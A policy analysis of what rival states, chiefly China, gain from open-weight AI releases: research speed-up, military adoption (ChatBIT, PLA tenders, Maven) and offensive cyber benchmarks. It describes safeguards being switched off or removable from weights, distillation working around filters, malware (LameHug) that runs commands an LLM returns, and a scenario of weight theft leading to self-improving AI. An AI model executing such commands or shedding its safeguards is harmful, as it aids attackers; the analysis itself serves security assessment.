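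An experiment of this kind with Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro would show which is the better base for a given purpose, and by how many points. An analyst could convert the points into months using the usual rate of progress on the same scale. The result would hold only for the training method used and would leave out whatever the engineers learned. To find out whether the better base let a lab release a product sooner, the analyst would also need the lab's internal schedule, which no Chinese lab has published.

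## What the rival's labs gain by using the model for AI research

Any lab that can run the released model can save labour by using it as a research assistant, in addition to the computation it can save by training on top of it. The model writes code, runs experiments and analyses results, and the lab uses that work to build its own next model, which may contain none of the released weights.

### What models contribute inside the leading labs

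The best evidence comes from American developers, who have the strongest models and publish some figures on how their staff use them. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

Anthropic had its own models rate how much of the work Claude did. "Led" matches level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on this scale quite subjective.

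The 26% measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work went. Calculating the speedup would also require knowing how long people would have taken to do the same tasks, and whether they would have done them at all. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) describes how Claude made over 800 fixes in one month to reduce a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Work like this raises Claude's share but doesn't bring the next model four years closer.

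On tasks with a clear goal, the gains can be very large. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

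Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 127 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had made a good choice, and asked Claude what it would have done. A second Claude, acting as judge, preferred the first one's suggestion to the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time.

Staff surveys are less reliable evidence. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticized a similar survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and because people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments,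 but the company expects a smaller speed-up in overall progress.

### The speed-up formula

Overall progress lags because a faster tool speeds up only part of the work. In computing this is known as Amdahl's law. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is a share of the time the work took before AI helped. Suppose a project used to take 100 days and AI now does 26 days' worth of it ten times as fast. The project now takes 74 + 2.6 = 76.6 days, so the lab works about 1.31 times as fast. Even if the AI's part took no time, the project would still take 74 days.

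To value a release, an analyst runs the formula twice, with and without the released model, and applies the difference to the duration of advantage:

months gained = duration of advantage × (speed with the release / speed without it − 1)

The two cases below are illustrations. Both use s = 10 and an advantage of four months.

| Change in f due to the release | Speed without | Speed with | Research is faster by | Gain over four months |
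|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 0.15 to 0.26 | 1.16 | 1.31 | 13% | half a month |
| from 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 96% | nearly four months |

The result depends heavily on how much of the work AI already does. Raising f by 0.11 makes research 13% faster if f starts at 0.15, but 35% faster if it starts at 0.69, because the same increase then removes a larger share of the remaining time.

The growth in a lab's code output is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up its work. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. If coding used to take half an engineer's time and every change also needed a fixed amount of other work,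 even instant coding would only double the output. An eightfold rise means that AI has sped up some of the other work too, or that much of the extra code needs little other work. Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

### What the pace of progress suggests

Researchers can also estimate AI's contribution from how fast a lab's models improve. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed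 that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The estimate is uncertain even for Anthropic. It rests partly on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's results on that index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same document.

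A share of 26% is too small to explain a doubling, because research would run only 1.35 times as fast if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and changed nothing else. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has made progress 1.8 times as fast, which would require f to be about one half at s = 10. Claude probably also speeds up many tasks that people still lead, which the 26% leaves out. METR's estimate may also be too high. In either case, it would be a mistake to treat Anthropic's percentage as f, and the first illustration does so only to show the arithmetic.

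### Why experiments limit the gain

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

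speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the increase needed at four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because new ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times. This agreement is only modest support because people are poor judges of their own speed-up.

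The same reasoning makes a release less valuable to a rival. The table's gains are right only if f is a share of everything that takes time, including waiting for experiments. If f is a share of the researchers' own work, the first illustration gives the lab 13% more labour, which speeds up algorithmic progress by only 6%. Cotra's figures imply that algorithms provide between half and two-thirds of overall progress, so the lab's models would improve 3 or 4% faster. Over four months, the lab would gain four or five days instead of half a month. In the second illustration, the gain falls from nearly four months to about one. The equal weighting of labour and compute is a rough assumption, but a lab short of chips has reason to expect the smaller figures.

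Agents also take up chips that the lab could have used for experiments. With 13% more labour, research slows under Cotra's equation if the agents take more than about 11% of the experiment chips. Chips that already run the lab's agents don't count towards this limit, since the lab can switch them to the new model. A lab with few chips may therefore gain more from replacing a weak model than from running many more agents.

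*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI from speeding up Anthropic's research further over the next year. The finding is weaker evidence that AI would keep speeding up research at a Chinese lab, which has far fewer chips for experiments than Anthropic.

### What the rival's own models already do

A released model helps a lab's research only as far as it improves on the models the lab already has. Amazon's Ergo should therefore add little to the research of a Chinese lab that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, except perhaps on very long tasks. A lab with covert access to Claude would gain even less from Ergo, though each question its researchers ask Claude may reveal the lab's plans to an American competitor.

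A release well ahead of China's best models could add much more. Anthropic's figure for work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, about as long as Chinese models usually trail American ones. Suppose a release raised a rival lab's f by the same amount, from 0.01 to 0.26. At s = 10, its research would run 29% faster, and a four-month advantage would gain it a little over one month of research before any discount for experiments. Assuming the same rise is generous, because Anthropic's staff have had months to build tools and habits around Claude and also use models that the company has not released. Rival researchers would start without those tools and with a model probably weaker than the developer's best.

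### Scenarios in which a rival steals the weights

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is the best-known description of rival research after a leak. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. China puts its new AI chips into one data centre with about 10% of the world's AI computing power, roughly as much as a single top American lab has. OpenBrain then automates coding and speeds up its research so much that China falls behind in software and responds by stealing OpenBrain's model weights.

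Supplements to *AI 2027* set out its assumptions about compute, timelines, takeoff (the speed-up once AI does the research), AI goals and security. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander says that many readers missed these supplements, and that they turn the story into a research-backed contribution. The team has also run a tabletop exercise more than 30 times. Every round starts in April 2027, when China is already running a stolen copy of an AI that is better than people at coding. The exercise can therefore explore how governments and companies might react, but not how much the theft accelerated China.

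One of the scenario's main inputs, the forecast of superhuman coding, extrapolates METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Epoch AI argues that the tasks behind this measure leave out much of real research, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear test of success. Other critics object that automated researchers would soon run out of chips for experiments. Kokotajlo's team accepts that this would slow progress but replies that faster thinking and many small efficiencies would still help. Most of the AI researchers the team surveyed guessed that a large number of AI helpers would speed up their work somewhat even with no extra compute, though none had worked in those conditions.

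The timing is also in dispute. The AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario, reported in a 2026 update that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers METR's doubling several months ahead of the original scenario. Mowshowitz also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

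Even if the scenario is right about theft, it probably overstates what an open release would do for China today. In the scenario, the thieves take the leading lab's best model, and companies seldom publish their best models. The thieves also have far more chips to use it with than China has today. If DeepSeek's founder was right that China had 5% of America's computing power in May 2026, the whole country's share of world computing power was less than half of what the scenario gives one Chinese project.

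### When research help would be worth more than the weights as a base

The lab in the earlier worked example saved two and a half months of cluster time by adapting a released base model. To gain as much from the model's research help during a four-month advantage, a lab would have to work 63% faster than with its existing models. At s = 10, the release would have to raise f from 0.5 to about 0.74. No published evidence shows that an open-weight release has given a Chinese lab a speedup close to this.

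That could change within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. If open-weight models reach that level a few months later, a release clearly ahead of China's best could be capable enough that small further improvements save a lot of time.

A lab could measure the effect by giving two groups of researchers the same problems and the same number of chips. One group would use the released model and the other the best model the lab already had. The lab would time how long each group took to achieve a set improvement in a small training run. This would be better evidence than the amount of code written or the number of experiments run, because it measures progress and includes the time spent waiting for chips.

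Outsiders would have to rely on indirect signs that the model was helping a lab's research. If a Chinese lab switched its research agents from its own model to an American one, and moved chips from training to running more of them, it would clearly value the help. Stronger evidence would come from labs that used the released model for research but still pretrained their own models from scratch. If those labs began to improve faster on private tests, and labs that had only trained on top of the weights did not, research help would be the more likely cause.

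## Military and intelligence uses

Armed forces and intelligence agencies would use a released model for jobs such as translating intercepted messages, searching reports and drafting plans. Much of this work involves secret data, so they may prefer a model they can run on their own computers to a better one on someone else's servers. An assessor estimating their gain has to allow for that preference and compare the released model with what they would have run instead.

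### Why these users want the weights

Weights appeal to a military mainly because they offer secrecy and control. A closed model from a domestic company would also keep the data in the country, but Cheung and Wang explain that the company could still cut off the service. With the weights, an army can test and fine-tune the model on classified data without showing that data to the developer.

American defence planners have similar reasons. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* points out that the Pentagon could use open models without certifying an outside developer. Several contractors could also compete to retrain and maintain them. The Pentagon's access to closed models has since proved unreliable. The Decoder reported that Washington had classified Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which effectively cut the company off from government work. A military with a model's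 weights on its own machines would keep that model through such a dispute, though it might not get the next version.

A military whose secrecy rules forbid everyday use of a closed model can still use distillation to get some of that model's ability onto a secret network. Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, describes how researchers in a Chinese military unit did this. They considered third-party models unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and then trained a domestic model on the summaries. The domestic model could run entirely inside military networks. Distillation is therefore one of a military's alternatives to a released model.

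### ChatBIT

The best-known military adaptation of American model weights is ChatBIT, a Chinese chatbot for questions about military intelligence. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, June 2024), a paper in a Chinese defence journal, describes the chatbot. Two of the six authors worked at the Academy of Military Sciences, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The other four worked at civilian universities, and Beijing's natural science fund paid for the research.

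The team built ChatBIT for open-source intelligence, or information from public sources, because existing models invented too many facts. It collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta's first Llama family. The team says the data was public, so ChatBIT is not an example of a military adapting a model to secret material.

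The team compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American researchers had made from the same LLaMA model. They scored both models on four standard measures of how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer.

| Measure | What it counts | ChatBIT's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | short runs of words that match the reference | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | single words in common | 3.21 |
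| ROUGE-2 | pairs of words in common | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | longest sequence of words in common | 1.59 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, but these measures cannot establish that, because a false answer can share most of its words with a true one. Fine-tuning on military dialogues also teaches a model to imitate their phrasing, which raises its scores whether or not its answers are more accurate. The abstract reports only how far ChatBIT outscored the other model, which does not show whether either was good enough to use.

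Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* for the Jamestown Foundation, gives two of the team's examples. Unlike Vicuna, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, and it gave a fuller explanation of a Chinese measure for evaluating weapons. Two examples chosen by the developers are weak evidence, but Cheung calls ChatBIT "a powerful model" and concludes that such adaptations are improving China's defence capabilities.

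Reuters brought the story to a wide audience on 1 November 2024. Pomfret and Pang (2024) wrote in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that ChatBIT had outperformed models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, and that the researchers had not explained how they defined performance. Their abstract does name the measures. The 90% figure misstates a claim by Vicuna's developers, who put their model at about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as the judge. ChatBIT's small lead over Vicuna therefore doesn't show that it came close to GPT-4.

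Nobody has shown that the PLA put ChatBIT into service. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm its capabilities or computing power, and they found nothing in the paper about deployment. The team listed strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore in future.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of the company's models was unauthorised and broke its rules, which forbid military use. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is flawed because the records were used for fine-tuning and the trillions of tokens for pretraining. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on about 70,000 conversations, so 100,000 is a normal number for turning a base model into a chatbot.

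Meta made a better argument in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), calling the role of a "single, and outdated" American model irrelevant when Chinese companies were releasing their own open models as fast as American companies, or faster. Whether that was true for the ChatBIT team depends on when it did the work.

### What Llama saved the ChatBIT team

Chinese military papers usually appear one to two years after the work they describe, according to *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung 2026). Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and the ChatBIT paper came out in June 2024, so the ChatBIT team probably did the work between spring 2023 and early 2024. During that time Chinese developers published several models of a similar size.

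| Model | Developer | Weights public | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | Zhipu and Tsinghua University | March 2023 | 6 billion |
| Baichuan-13B | Baichuan | July 2023 | 13 billion |
| InternLM-20B | Shanghai AI Laboratory | September 2023 | 20 billion |
| Qwen-14B | Alibaba | September 2023 | 14 billion |

If the team began in April 2023, using LLaMA meant it did not have to wait about three months for a Chinese model of the same size or settle for a smaller one. If it began after July, LLaMA saved it no time. A Chinese model might have suited the task better, since Cheung's 2024 article reports that Chinese researchers complained about how little Chinese text Llama was trained on.

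The computation saved was also small by a state's standards. Meta trained LLaMA-13B on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion, or 7.8 × 10^22, operations. At the rate Meta later achieved with Llama 3.1, that is about 65,000 GPU-hours, or $130,000 at $2 an hour. A university group might not have had that money, and would also have needed data and engineers. The Academy of Military Sciences could surely have found all three if the project had mattered enough.

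The ChatBIT team probably chose LLaMA mainly for convenience. Vicuna's developers had published their training code, so the team could follow a tested method and compare its result with Vicuna.

ChatBIT is also a poor example of the effects of an open release. Pomfret and Pang identify its base model as Llama 2, but the model given in the abstract is LLaMA-13B, from the family whose restricted weights leaked in 2023. The team may have used a leaked copy. If so, ChatBIT is as much an example of the effects of weak security as of a decision to publish.

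### From Llama to DeepSeek and Qwen

Other Chinese defence researchers experimented with Llama in 2024. According to Cheung, a team at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, had Llama 2 choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat. The simulation's reward score rose by about 25 to 31%. Researchers at an institute of the arms maker Norinco studied using Llama 2 to control simulated troops.

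By late 2024 the PLA was asking suppliers for Chinese models. The requests below come from two accounts of its procurement notices. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* is by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) is an IANS news report on a November 2026 investigation by two US House committees.

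| Date | Purpose of the request | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | work on a military office network | GLM (Zhipu) |
| March 2025 | a training range for cyber operations | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | translation, document work, analysis of flight paths and images | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | servers for a command information system | Qwen and DeepSeek |
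| May 2026 | software and agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| July 2026 | medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |

DeepSeek was the PLA's clear favourite in 2025. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that year that indicated use of DeepSeek models and only one that mentioned Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that called for DeepSeek. The PLA's procurement platform publishes about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months, so the documents found are a tiny share of its purchases. Cheung and Lau call adoption "nascent".

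Most of the PLA's AI projects seem to be trials. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, covering everything from language models to drones. Most of the requests it reviewed had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and it found none for a major weapons system. The collection leaves out classified purchases, which may include the most important ones.

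The best evidence of actual use concerns routine work. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, PLA hospitals have reportedly used DeepSeek to suggest treatment plans to military doctors. Cheung and Lau cite a senior AVIC engineer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters and said his team used DeepSeek in its research. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges it "very likely" that the PLA and China's defence industry have adapted foreign and domestic models for intelligence work, but only "likely" that the PLA has bought such tools. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

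PLA writers disagree about DeepSeek's value, and their papers are not always a good guide to the technology. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models are the same size, and neither would fit on a small drone. Yet Cheung and Lau cite experts at an artillery academy who consider R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles and the "more compact" V3 better suited to them, though prone to assigning targets too aggressively. The mistake about size may be the experts' or Cheung and Lau's, but either way it is a reason not to treat such papers as evidence of what the PLA can field.

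American weights may still be in use under Chinese names. The laboratory that wanted DeepSeek-70B in May 2025 probably meant DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter adaptation of Llama 3. An assessor who searches tenders only for "Llama" would miss such cases.

### What a new American release would add for the PLA

A new American model would have to be better than several Chinese models that PLA units already know how to run. It would also face political obstacles. McFaul and Bresnick report that many PLA requests require domestic technology, though others specify American chips. A military may also fear that a foreign developer has trained hidden behaviour into the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly warns that ordinary tests may not detect the risks of Chinese models used by American companies.

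The release could still help the PLA indirectly. McFaul and Bresnick observe that commercial labs, not the government, build China's most capable models, and that the PLA then adopts them. If DeepSeek or Alibaba learns something from an American release, PLA units may benefit without downloading it. This gain depends on the release accelerating the labs' work, so an assessor who has already estimated that acceleration should trace its military effects and not count them as a separate head start.

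For direct use, the assessor can compare the released model with the best alternative on one task. In an invented example, an intelligence agency collects a million documents a month, of which 10,000 matter. Its current Chinese model, fine-tuned on the agency's own files, finds 90% of the documents that matter. A newly released American model, fine-tuned in the same way, finds 93% with no more false alarms.

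gain per month = 10,000 × (0.93 − 0.90) = 300 documents

If an equally good Chinese model arrives after four months, the release has given the agency 1,200 extra documents. If security checks take up three of those months, the gain is only 300. Crediting the release with everything the new model found would give 9,300 documents a month, 31 times the actual monthly gain of 300. However, the formula gives every document equal weight, and a single one that reveals a submarine's position could be worth more than the rest.

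CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by their absolute capabilities as well as by how far behind they are. That makes sense for a commander who may have to face those systems, but it doesn't help with deciding whether to release a model, because that decision can only change what China has in addition to its own systems.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

There is little public evidence that these three states have used open-weight models for military or intelligence purposes. The clearest case is Russian. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug that sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and ran the commands the model returned. CERT-UA linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The model was Chinese, and the hackers reached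 it through Hugging Face's online service, so they did not need to run the weights themselves.

Microsoft and OpenAI reported in February 2024 that hacking groups linked to Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's closed models for tasks such as research and basic coding. There is little comparable evidence that either state's forces run open-weight models. They may do so undetected, since a unit that runs downloaded weights on an isolated network leaves no record with a provider. An estimate of a released model's value to these states therefore has to rest mainly on what they could do with it using the hardware and staff they have.

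### Claude and the Maven system

The most prominent reported use of a frontier model in war is by the United States, in Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

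Claude's role in the strikes is uncertain, including in the one that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

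The case shows that a military can put a closed frontier model into a wartime system if the developer is willing to supply it. How much the model contributed is unclear, because nobody has published a comparison of Maven with and without Claude. The pace of the strikes also depended on satellites, databases, trained staff, aircraft and missiles, none of which a rival gets by downloading a model.

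China probably now has a model with the general capability it needs, since Kimi K3 is about as capable as the best public American models were when the war began. If the PLA cannot match Maven today, the reason is more likely its data, its sensors or how it has connected them than the lack of an American language model.

### Papers, tenders and dependence

Readers can easily mistake a research paper about a military AI system for evidence that the system is in service. Cheung's 2024 article has the heading "Llama-Based Models Deployed for Predictive Policing and Electronic Warfare", but the section describes studies and a simulation. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from Singapore, treats ChatBIT as a security concern for Asia without citing any military unit that uses it.

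A tender is better evidence than a paper because someone in the military has asked for the system. But the project may fail or never start, and a signed contract doesn't prove that soldiers use the product. Tenders can also be counted twice. IANS describes a July cyber range notice with the same two phrases, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", as the one from March 2025, so both notices may belong to a single project. Before treating a system as fielded, an assessor should look for a named unit that uses it regularly and some account of the results.

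The absence of a paper about Kimi K3 is no evidence that PLA researchers have ignored it. Because of the delay in publishing, papers from 2026 mostly describe experiments with models from 2024, and the PLA has no reason to publish its best work.

Even proof of use would not establish dependence. The ChatBIT team used Llama, but a Chinese model of the same size was freely available for most of the period in which the team could have done the work. An assessor can test for dependence by asking what the user would do without the model and how much worse the result would be. Some of the PLA's requests help answer this. The hospital software it sought in July 2026 could run on DeepSeek or Qwen, so the buyers evidently expected either to do the job.

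## Offensive cyber capability

Hacking is the clearest test of whether a released frontier model would give a capable rival something it lacks. Testers can measure hacking ability directly, because a model either takes control of a simulated target or fails to. A state can use that ability within days of a release, since hacking needs no new aircraft, sensors or factories. The state can also use it in secret, because the developer can't watch hackers who run the weights on their own machines. Anthropic could report an espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI in autumn 2025 because the hackers were using Claude. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privately run agents could transform such campaigns because they help with many tasks.

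### Four to seven months behind

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares open-weight and closed models on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight require an expert with more than ten years of it. The second is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

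Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good on the narrow tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the cyber ranges it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. It treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and because a model can stall in a long attack through poor planning rather than lack of hacking skill.

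Later measurements gave similar lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) uses a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and finds Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) describes tests on three new ranges with stronger security and concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

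| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | earlier closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | about 4.5 months |

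*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the last lag, which runs to the model's launch in October. The lag is 12 days longer if counted to the day Moonshot published the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot had also removed hacking material from the training data.

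### Kimi K3 and the top milestone

A model that lags another by a few months can be far less capable. The best example is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which the two government institutes published on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model.

The evaluation used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws from part of Google's Chrome browser and grades its progress towards a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. At the top milestone, the attacker can run any code on the target.

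| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks reaching the top milestone, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven of theirs. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not interfere. This is the right comparison for a release, because a state with the weights could remove the safeguards itself.

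The assessment was preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone. A score of zero also does not prove that the model could never reach the top milestone, since a model that succeeds on 7% of such tasks would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty. A state that can try thousands of targets could make use of a 7% success rate.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at general work. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so a lab that trained on Claude's answers would have collected few examples of offensive work. The institutes did not test this explanation, and Moonshot may have put its effort into other skills. If the explanation is right, distillation is a poor substitute for released weights in this field, because the weights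 would include the hacking skill that filters block in the closed service.

### Why a lag can hide a difference in kind

Matching a rival's model to an earlier leading model shows how many months behind the rival is, but not how far the leader has advanced since then. AISI's July study put GLM-5.2 four months behind because it matched a model from February. But in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them.

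Long attacks make such jumps more likely to matter. If an attack has n steps and a model succeeds at each with probability p, then

chance of completing the attack = pⁿ

If an attack has 32 steps, a model that succeeds at 93% of them completes about one attack in ten, and a model that succeeds at 98.7% completes about two in three. These are roughly the completion rates of Kimi K3 and the leading American models, respectively. A small improvement at each step therefore makes success frequent enough for an operator to plan around. This calculation is only approximate, since real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry. It gives averages of about 12 and 26 completed steps, fewer than the 17 and 28.5 that the testers recorded.

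OpenAI's models show a sharper change. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range with stronger controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. Faisal reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 failed in all 12 of their attempts. A model at GPT-6 Astra's level released in December 2026 would therefore give China an ability that no open-weight model has shown in these tests. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

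A difference in kind can also disappear quickly. On 14 August, 22 days after the Kimi K3 assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against Kimi K3's 32%. Z.ai had let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

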